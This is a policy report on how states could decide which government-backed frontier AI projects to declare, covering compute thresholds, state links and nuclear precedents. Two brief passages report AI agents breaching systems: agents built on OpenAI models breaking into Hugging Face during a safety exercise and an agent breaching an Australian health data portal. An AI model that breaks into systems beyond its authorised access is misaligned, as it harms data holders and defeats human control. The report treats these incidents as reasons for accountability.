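# Deciding which government-backed frontier AI projects a state should declare

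## What it means for a state to declare its AI projects

In arms control, a declaration is a written statement that a state gives to other states about its own activities, usually every year and on an agreed form. Governments exchange declarations about their military spending, trade in conventional arms and biological defence research. As of December 2026, no state makes such a declaration about advanced AI, listing the frontier AI projects it runs or supports. A frontier AI project is, roughly, an organised effort to develop general-purpose AI near the most capable level of its time.

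The first obstacle to declaring AI projects is deciding which ones to list. Private companies build much of the most capable AI, often with the support of public land, money, contracts or orders, and governments keep some of the work secret. Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners launched at the White House in 2025, is mostly private but has government endorsement. The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme of AI for science, is a government project that relies on private firms. An official in Washington would need a rule for deciding whether to declare each, and an official in Beijing reading the declaration would need to know that rule.

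### Declarations as confidence-building measures

Declarations are a type of confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that states take to reduce mistrust by showing one another what they are doing. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In that act, 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let observers attend. The United States and the Soviet Union had used such measures before the term existed. They set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed to limit military activity in international waters and give notice of naval exercises. By 1990 the Vienna Document had added annual exchanges of military information and on-site inspections.

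Puscas separates transparency and cooperation measures, which are things a state should do, from constraint measures, which are things it should avoid. A list of AI projects would be only a transparency measure. A state that declares a project does not promise to stop it, slow it or open it to inspectors.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that voluntary measures such as declarations have no legal force, and that a state can revoke them to protest at a competitor's behaviour. They see this as an advantage, since governments will join a voluntary scheme at a time when they will not sign treaties. However, Puscas, drawing on a workshop of UNIDIR's experts, notes that states come to expect compliance even with voluntary measures, and react sternly when a government abruptly abandons a practice it has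 followed for decades. Drafters should therefore take care with the first declaration, because a state that lists nine projects one year and four the next after tightening its definition will have to explain the missing five to readers inclined to suspect the worst.

Shoker and colleagues cite the exchange of missile-launch data as evidence that the method can survive a crisis. Russia kept sending the United States information about launches during its invasion of Ukraine, through risk-reduction centres that date from the Cold War. The example is encouraging, but it is an easy case because a missile launch is a single event with a time and a place, and both governments can recognise one. An AI project's start and end, location and ownership are harder to define.

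### What a list would be for

A government that knows little about a rival's AI work has to plan for what the rival might be doing, and with AI the range of possibilities is unusually wide. Shoker and colleagues observe that developers can adapt one general-purpose model to summarise intelligence, pick out targets or automate cyber operations, so knowing that someone has the model reveals little about what they intend to do with it. They add that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

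With a list of declared projects, intelligence analysts who notice a very large new data centre, a burst of hiring or an unexplained purchase of chips could try to match it to an entry, which would leave them with fewer things to worry about. The list would also give diplomats something specific to ask about. Asking a foreign ministry "You declared one project at this laboratory; why has the site doubled its power supply?" is far easier than accusing the state of running a secret programme, and easier still when there is an earlier year's entry for comparison.

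The most practical benefit of a declaration may be that it gives other governments a name and a telephone number. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A foreign government facing a similar breach will want to know quickly whether the agents belong to a company, a ministry or a company working for a ministry, and which office can switch them off.

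A state can still leave its most sensitive project off the list, and the list alone won't reveal the omission. But leaving it out would be a lie, and if the project came to light, the government would be in a more awkward position than if it had declared nothing. An honest list, on the other hand, could show a rival's spies where to look, or persuade the rival that it has fallen behind and must hurry. This is a reasonable objection, but it applies more to detailed entries than to short ones that name only the project and the body responsible.

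### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

The official steps closest to declaring AI projects are between the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to launch talks on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Trump had lowered expectations beforehand, writing that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", as AFP reported in the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

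Neither government defined the technology it had agreed to talk about. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced that the leaders would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies", but did not specify which technologies were applicable. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), announced the same two arrangements as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", also without a definition. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the ministry, when asked about the American term, said it "respects the US side's wording" and called for the parties to keep seeking consensus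 as the technology develops. On paper, the two governments have not agreed on what their dialogue covers.

The US-China communication channel for AI incidents is also loosely defined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, noted that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each would pass on.

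US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a few details on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He described exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned the two countries to "harbor no illusions" about their differences over AI.

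Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is one official's televised account, and the United States had not yet published its own version of the talks when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese state agency Xinhua, reported a more general appeal by Xi to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said that the two men had discussed superintelligence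 with strong interest but had not gone into what it meant. This detail agrees with the September texts but deserves less weight, because it comes from a news aggregator, BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Neither government's September announcement included an exchange of project lists, but the incident channel would require some of the same work. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The same holds for declaring projects, because a ministry can declare only the projects it knows about, and companies hold much of the information it would need.

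The United States and China may not be able to agree on anything more ambitious for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most they can achieve, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would start with something even more modest, a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

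Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, has called for states to agree on a shared vocabulary first. The advice is sensible, since one dialogue already goes by two names. But a common glossary can take years, and there is a precedent for starting without one. When the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed on their first confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013, they recognised that they had no agreed terminology and that misunderstandings could follow. They decided that each state would voluntarily share a list of its own national terms, and left a consensus glossary as a longer-term goal. States could do the same with AI declarations by attaching the definitions they used. Readers could then at least tell whether something was missing because a state had defined a term differently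 or because it had left something out.

### What the existing proposals leave open

Work on confidence-building for AI has dealt mostly with models and incidents, and much less with programmes. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop whose participants identified six candidate measures, none of them a register of national projects. The six were crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation of models and systems, labels that show the origin of AI-made content, joint red-teaming and table-top exercises, and sharing datasets and evaluations. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find out what it can be made to do.

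Shoker and colleagues, several of whom worked on those proceedings, developed the idea of a data exchange the following year. They proposed that governments that had signed a US-led declaration on responsible military AI share red-team findings and evaluation results with each other. Evaluations reveal what a model can do with less risk of revealing how it was built, which matters when even allies hesitate to share the architecture behind a military capability. They concede that such tests give only a partial view, since nobody can ask a large model enough questions to find all its capabilities.

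An exchange of test results covers only models that a government has already decided to discuss, so it cannot take the place of a declaration. It does not help a rival who suspects that there is an undisclosed laboratory with another model. Shoker and colleagues insist that private developers must take part, because frontier AI comes mostly from companies, but they do not ask when a government should report a company's work.

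Puscas found states in a similar position. Governments with very different aims in the UN talks on autonomous weapons all speak well of confidence-building measures, some as a complement to a binding treaty and others as a goal in themselves. Yet in 2024 she found no advanced multilateral discussion of what such measures for AI would look like or which actors would take part. Several of the measures she surveys in older fields come close to a list of programmes. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange information on their national biological defence research, and a UN expert group on outer space recommended that states publish information on their space research and application programmes.

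The same expert group drew up a short test for any proposed measure, covering who should carry it out, what it consists of, and why, when and how it should be done. Under "what", the group asked whether the measure is "clearly identified and understood". A proposal that states should declare their frontier AI projects would not currently meet that criterion.

### Four questions for the drafter

To pass it, whoever writes the form has to answer four questions. It helps to take them in order, because each answer leaves fewer cases for the next question.

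1. How advanced must the work be? With no lower limit, a state would have to declare the spam filter in its tax office. With a limit that is too high or out of date, it could leave out the system its neighbours most want to hear about.
2. How much state involvement makes a project the state's? The tie between a government and a project, or state link, may be ownership, funding, direction, a contract, a supply of land, data or computing, or a right of access or veto. Few large AI developers have none of these.
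3. What is the unit? One activity can appear on a form as a company, a site, a model, a training run or a named government initiative, and the length of the list will depend more on that choice than on how much AI work the state is doing.
4. What may the state withhold? Governments will not describe all their military and intelligence work to rivals, and a form that requires it will attract either no signatures or false entries.

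A poor answer to the second question can mislead a rival even when the state fills in the form honestly. In an invented case, a company leases land from its country's defence ministry, builds a data centre there with its own money and trains a commercial model in it. The ministry rents a tenth of the computing capacity. If the form covers only projects that the government owns, the state leaves the site out. Its rival, which has satellite photographs of a huge data centre on defence ministry land, takes the omission for concealment and begins to doubt the other entries. If the form covers every project with any link to the state, the state lists the site along with several hundred university grants and office software contracts. The rival may then read the entry as an admission that all the company's research serves the military, and speed up its own programme in reply. Or it may decide that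 the state added the minor entries to hide the few that matter.

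## Deciding which AI work is advanced enough to declare

A government could judge how advanced a project is by the computation used to train its model, the size of its computing site, what the finished model can do, or what its sponsors say it is for. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York relied mainly on training computation when deciding which companies to regulate.

### Training computation and the laws that use it

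Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. They train a model by running examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters. The total number of operations used in training is a rough measure of the model's scale.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. They know the approximate size of a training run much earlier, because they have to set aside the chips for it.

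The EU's threshold is in Article 51 of its AI Act, which deals with general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to the European market. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, still gives that figure. According to a recital to the Act, the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the long first stage on a very large body of data), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes).

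California's threshold is ten times higher. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same number and wording, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

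The American wording suits a declaration better than the European wording. A government may use a model internally and keep training it for years without ever deploying it commercially, so a count that stops at deployment would be hard to apply.

The other provisions of these laws would suit a declaration badly because legislators wrote them to regulate companies. The EU wanted developers of the most capable models to test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. California's legislature wanted to keep up with frontier development without burdening smaller companies, so it reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A ministry's own laboratory sells nothing, so it would never meet that condition. The EU's definition excludes models still in research that have not reached the market, and New York exempts the Empire AI consortium and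 academic research at accredited universities. A drafter who copied these provisions along with the number would exempt many of the projects that foreign governments most want to know about.

### From chips to operations

A government that runs a project can work out the computation from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the formula:

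C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U the average share of that speed it achieves. The guidelines list a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 10^15, for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days, but reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes only about 29.

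The alternative is to work from the model's design. For a standard large language model, the total is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). A model with a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens comes to 10^26. A ministry that depends on a company's figures can use both methods to check one against the other. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, warns that complex model designs make such estimates harder and that the methods need standardising.

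Other governments can seldom check the result. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, although its reported ability to find software vulnerabilities led the White House that spring to consider reviewing models before release. Anthropic may have trained it with less computation, but more likely nobody outside the company had a reliable figure.

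### Sites, test results and stated aims

A large computing site is easier to see than a training run. Belfield wrote in 2024 that frontier development depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", and at that time US companies had to notify their government of large data centres. To apply a site test, a government needs to know how many AI chips are in one place, how fast they are and who uses them. It can derive the size limit from the training threshold. For example, a site with about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

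The site test has the advantage that it can be applied before training starts, whatever the occupants are doing. But it would also cover commercial cloud services and weather centres, and it would miss a developer who spread a run across several smaller sites.

Measured capability is closest to what rivals worry about. Article 51 allows a model to qualify through "indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission can designate one below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A capability test would cover the small, efficient models that a computation threshold misses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave that weakness of thresholds as a reason for vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he warned that smaller, specialised models could prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered.

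However, a government has no score to report until the model exists, and by then the project may be two years old. Rival states would have to agree on the tests, and a state that wanted to keep a model off the list could run them badly. Even an accurate score might reveal more about a military project than its government would accept.

Judging a project by its stated purpose requires the least technical knowledge. An official can read the charter or budget request before the project has bought any chips. But governments choose their own descriptions. One ministry could describe a frontier laboratory as a centre for digital services, while another could announce a "superintelligence" programme that consists of a few AI office assistants. The September texts from Washington and Beijing did not define even the name of their own dialogue, which suggests that agreeing on a label would settle little.

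A project's purpose is more useful for ruling out declaration than for requiring it. California's definition of a foundation model, for example, requires a broad data set, general output and adaptability to many tasks, so it excludes a model that only forecasts the weather. A state that relied on such an exclusion would have to show that the model was narrow in practice, regardless of the purpose stated in the project's charter.

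### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in (log 10)/(log r) years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a 10^26 FLOP job to need only 10^25 | Computation for the same job after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
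| Threefold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

These rates are assumptions. The real rate is uncertain because it can differ between capabilities and because leading developers publish little about how they train their models. None of the three laws specifies a rate. But even the slowest rate in the table would make a threshold obsolete within the life of an ordinary arms control agreement. At the threefold rate, a state that needed 100,000 H100s for 29 days could do the same work two years later with 10,000, and would no longer have to declare it under a threshold of 10^26.

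A fixed threshold also becomes too low as the largest training runs grow. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP against 2 × 10^21, and considers another increase of that size possible by 2030. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be two thousand times the American threshold of 10^26. By then, a list of every project above that threshold could include many that are far behind the leaders, and still miss efficient models that would have counted as frontier work a few years earlier.

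All three laws provide for review. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions. From 2028, New York's AI office must include any recommendations it has in an annual report. These arrangements depend on a single authority that can change the rule. Rival states have no such authority over them, and either could block a revision that would bring its own project onto the list.

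### Work that fits the tests badly

Reinforcement learning after pre-training can push a model over a threshold months after its developers thought it was finished. If pre-training took 7 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer then spent 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total has passed 10^26. Much of the computation in this stage can go to generating the model's attempts at a task rather than to updating the model afterwards. The European Commission tells developers to count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even when they discard most of the data, and the same reasoning would include failed attempts. The Commission leaves out the training of the separate reward models that score the attempts. A state should say in its declaration whether its figure includes failed attempts and reward model training, because otherwise two states with identical projects could report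 quite different totals.

Distillation is harder to deal with because the computation used to train a distilled model is a poor guide to its ability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model acquires much of the larger one's skill for a fraction of the cost. Under the EU guidelines, the computation that trained the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed that clause, together with a $100 million cost test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). CSIS thinks the clause was a response to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model whose low cost caused alarm in January 2025, and points out that naming one technique would have missed small, powerful models made with another. Whether a state should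 declare a distilled model depends partly on who owns the larger one. If the state has already listed the larger model, rivals learn little from the declaration of a distilled copy. But if a state laboratory has distilled a foreign company's model, the copy may be the most capable system that the state controls, and a training threshold could exclude it.

Large deployments of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may involve no training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s running agents for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That is more than twelve times the American threshold, but none of it would count towards the threshold because it isn't training. The breach of Hugging Face, which involved agents, showed why a foreign government might want a telephone number to call. Only the site test reliably covers these deployments.

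Agents also make it harder to count training computation. The EU guidelines exclude computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory experiments. That exclusion no longer clearly applies if agents run the experiments and feed the results directly into the next model.

Scientific models can be very large and still narrow. The European Commission gives the example of a model for weather patterns or physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times its indicative figure of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. The model is outside the definition because it can do only one kind of task. A declaration of frontier AI should leave out such narrow models too, even dangerous ones. States should instead include a system for designing pathogens, for instance, in the information they already exchange about biological defence. Whether to declare the buildings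 is a separate question, because computers bought for science, such as those of the Genesis Mission, can also train general-purpose models.

The many government offices that send questions to a commercial model, give it documents or connect it to other software are users, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. An office becomes a developer when it trains a model or pays someone else to train one for it. The AI Act draws a similar line. Its definition of a provider includes a public authority that develops a model or has one developed, if the authority then puts it on the market.

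Fine-tuning falls between the two. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an organisation that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the organisation cannot know or estimate that amount, fixed thresholds apply instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold for models with systemic risk as a third of 10^25 FLOP.

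The one-third rule keeps small adaptations out, but it allows more additional training as the original model gets larger. A military laboratory that started from a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP of its own and still count only as a modifier. It would be better for a declaration to compare the laboratory's own training compute with the same absolute threshold that applies to other developers.

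### A threshold fixed in advance or a relative one

With a fixed threshold, a laboratory knows before it starts training whether it will have to report, and its ministry can compare one year's list with the next. California's legislature similarly told the officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated, as described above, and this problem is more serious between rivals because neither can update the number alone.

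A relative threshold would cover, for example, any project within a factor of ten of the largest known training run. This threshold rises with the frontier, so the list stays short and nobody has to renegotiate a number. The EU's underlying definition is already relative. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission does not treat that as a fixed level.

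But the "largest known" run is an unreliable basis for a threshold, because the public record may leave out the newest models. If one country announces a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a rival's project at 1.5 × 10^26 no longer has to be declared, even though its capabilities haven't changed. A country with fewer chips might have nothing to declare. A relative threshold based on computation also makes the problem of efficiency worse, because it rises while the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls.

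### A combined rule

The fixed threshold should therefore decide whether a project appears on the list, and a relative one should decide only how much the state says about it. A state would declare a project that develops or runs general-purpose AI if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. The project has used, or plans to use in the coming year, more than 10^25 FLOP to train one model. The total includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and private synthetic data, before or after deployment. Where the project starts from someone else's model, only its own training counts.
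2. The project has the main use of a site that can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, whether it trains models there or runs them.
3. The government has restricted access to the project's model because of what it can do, or its own tests show that the model matches one already on the list.

Setting the threshold at 10^25 rather than 10^26 will bring in some projects that are no longer at the frontier. This is better than leaving out projects that should be declared, because a missing entry can look like concealment, while an unnecessary one only adds a few lines. Epoch's count of about eighteen known models suggests that the list would still be manageable, especially since it would include only projects with a state link. The lower threshold also gives the parties more time before efficiency gains allow frontier models to be trained with less compute than it specifies. If they cannot agree on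 a revision, the old threshold stays, and the list gets longer rather than shorter as the largest training runs grow.

Under the third condition, a government's own conduct can be evidence. CSIS records that in June 2026 the United States barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A government that takes such a step has already decided, without needing an international benchmark, that the model is unusually capable. The condition still depends on states being honest, because they can keep both their restrictions and their test results secret.

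Under the relative threshold, projects within a factor of ten of the largest run that any party has declared would need a fuller entry. Every party would know the size of that run from the lists. A state that exaggerated its own run would reduce the detail that others had to give, but their projects would still be listed.

The form should tell states to list any project whose upper estimate of training compute is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a project reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. If a state omits such a project and a rival later calculates a higher figure, the rival won't know whether the omission was due to an estimation error.

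## Deciding how much government involvement makes a project the state's

A project that meets the technical conditions belongs on a state's list only if the government is sufficiently involved in it. Governments take part in large AI projects in many ways, from owning the laboratory to leasing it land, and most of these involve much less than running the project. The drafter has to say which kinds of involvement count, alone or together, and where an official should look for evidence of them.

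### The links and the evidence for them

Ownership is the easiest link to document. A share register or annual report shows the size of a government's holding, and the company's articles of association set out the votes and board seats that go with it. Officials need to trace holdings through investment funds and state banks. If a state owns 60% of a fund that owns 30% of a laboratory, its economic interest is 18%, but it controls the fund and so can vote the whole 30%. Even a single share can carry special rights, such as the right to block a sale, so a declaration should list the government's rights as well as its percentage holding.

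Government funding appears in budgets, grant agreements and audit reports. Cash grants are simple to count. Loan guarantees are harder, because a guarantee costs the treasury nothing unless the borrower defaults, yet it may be the only reason a bank agreed to lend. Tax relief is harder still, because any company that builds a data centre may be able to claim it. A workable definition would count grants, loans and guarantees for a particular project and leave out tax relief open to every business.

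Direction means that officials decide what the project does, such as which models it trains and when it stops. The evidence may be written instructions, a ministry's approval of research plans, or a power to appoint and dismiss the director. Direction reveals more about a government's intentions than any other link, but it can leave very few written records, since a minister can give an instruction by phone. A national strategy to lead in AI does not count as direction of any one laboratory.

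A contract's statement of work, which describes what the contractor must deliver, matters more than its price. Paying a company to train a model ties the state to the project much more closely than buying licences for a finished model, even if the company keeps the model afterwards. Procurement notices often show which of the two a government is paying for, but governments seldom publish them for secret work.

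Leases, data-sharing agreements and allocations of time on public supercomputers show that a government supplies land, data or computing. This support can be worth more to a project than money, because a company can borrow money from a bank but may have no other source for a country's health records. The strength of the evidence depends on the terms. Leasing an industrial plot at the market rent is weak evidence of government involvement, while free use of a site inside a military base is strong evidence. Foreign analysts can see a site in satellite photographs but not the terms of its lease.

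A government may also have a right to use a model before anyone else, to inspect its weights or to block its release. The evidence is usually a contract clause, a licence or an official order. It makes sense to count rights over a named project, but to count general powers only once a government has used them. Many governments can requisition private property in an emergency, and if unused powers like this counted, every company in those countries would have a state link. The American ban on foreign users of Mythos and Fable would count, although it required no grant or shareholding.

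### The nuclear precedent

States have already agreed on a definition of this kind for nuclear research. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) negotiated the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (INFCIRC/540, 1997), a standard text for giving the agency more information and access. In presenting the American version to Congress, the US State Department argued in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that such broad declarations make it much harder for a state to hide the early stages of a weapons programme.

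Article 2.a(i) of the protocol covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not involve nuclear material. Engineers can do much of the work of developing a centrifuge before they put any uranium in it, so inspectors who only count uranium would miss that work. A state must give a general description and the location of all such research that is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. Any one of these links is enough, and the article sets no minimum amount of funding.

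The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) interpret the phrase to cover any fuel-cycle research in which the state is involved, and give ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples of involvement. The guidelines are advice, but their sample entries for an invented country, Ruritania, help with borderline cases. Ruritania declares a privately funded study of laser enrichment because it takes place in a government laboratory. It also declares a university's reactor simulation sponsored by a group of private utilities and the science ministry, without saying how much the ministry pays. Under the guidelines, each entry should describe the state's connection to the work.

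Article 2.b(i) covers research with none of these links. The state must make "every reasonable effort" to provide the same kind of description, but only for the most sensitive work: enrichment, reprocessing nuclear fuel, and processing certain radioactive waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. This duty applies only to research on the state's own territory, whereas the state must declare research that it funds or controls anywhere in the world.

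Article 18 defines the research as work specifically related to developing a process or system in one of seven areas, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. It excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" and work on subjects such as medical applications and improved maintenance. To identify basic research, the IAEA suggests asking whether the work would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application relates directly to one of the listed processes. A chemist measuring reaction rates for use in a new reprocessing method would answer yes to both questions. If the chemist instead wanted to recover an isotope for hospitals, the answer to the second question would be no, and the state would not have to report the work.

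The duty to report private research is softer for a legal reason. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how negotiators realised early on that the draft covered private activities about which many governments had no power to demand information. Belgium suggested making the reporting duties subject to national law, but such a general exception risked cancelling the duties, since each state writes its own laws. The final text has no such exception for reporting. It limits the softer duty, to make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, to private research and to activities near a nuclear site that the agency asks about.

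The United States then made the softer international duty compulsory in domestic law. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2017), part of the US Commerce Department, an organisation must submit Form AP-3 if it does civil fuel-cycle research with a link to the US government, and Form AP-4 if it does private research on enrichment, reprocessing or the specified waste. An organisation unsure whether it must report can ask the bureau, which must reply within ten business days.

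### Two levels of duty for AI

Under a similar arrangement for AI, a state would have to submit a full entry for every project that was above the technical threshold and had a sufficient link to the state. This would apply wherever the computers were, because a government can rent computing in another country. For private projects without such a link, the state would make every reasonable effort to give the company's name, the location and a contact.

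The protocol has a narrower list of subjects for private research, and an AI declaration could similarly set a higher threshold for private projects. For example, states might declare their own projects above 10^25 FLOP but purely private ones only above 10^26. This would add few entries, since few known models exceed the higher threshold. Until a government had a domestic law like the American nuclear rules, its "reasonable effort" might consist only of reading company press releases.

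Some of the nuclear wording, such as "funded", would work badly for AI. A state can fairly easily declare everything it has funded in a field with few specialised laboratories. Public money is much more widespread in AI, and a small research grant to a company with a $10 billion budget is weak evidence of who is in charge.

The term "specifically authorized" could cause more trouble, because the IAEA's guidelines treat licensing as a form of state involvement. If one country required a licence for every large training run and its rival did not, the first would have to give full entries for all its private laboratories and the rival would give none, even if both governments were equally involved. An AI rule should therefore count permission a government gives a project for the government's own purposes, and ignore a licence that every developer needs.

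The exclusion for basic science doesn't work well for AI either. An improved training method may be a scientific advance and also apply directly to general-purpose models within weeks, so the IAEA's two questions would exempt very little research. The computation threshold is a better way to exempt basic research. A university group working on the theory of learning will normally use far less than 10^25 FLOP, and if it doesn't, other governments have reason to know about it.

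AI declarations would also have different readers from nuclear ones. Under the nuclear protocol, states report to an international agency that must protect their secrets, can ask for clarification and has some rights of access. An AI declaration would go directly to rival governments, which have neither the agency's duties nor its inspectors. Even with the agency's protections, the United States accepted the protocol only with a right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. The protocol is therefore a poor guide to how candid states would be with one another about AI, though it is a good source of definitions.

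### Why a test for blame is too narrow

International law already has rules on when the conduct of a private person or company counts as a state's. The standard statement of them is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 but did not turn them into a treaty.

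Article 4 covers the organs of a state, including its ministries, armed forces and courts. It would cover a defence ministry's own laboratory. Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners under contract. Their conduct counts as the state's when they are using that authority. Training a model would not normally involve governmental authority, though using one to decide visa applications might. Article 8 covers people who carry out the conduct on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

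The leading case on control is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the court to hold the United States responsible for their violations of the laws of war. The court decided that the violations would count as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place, and that even heavy dependence on American support was not enough. In its 1999 Tadić judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but that test also required more than money and equipment.

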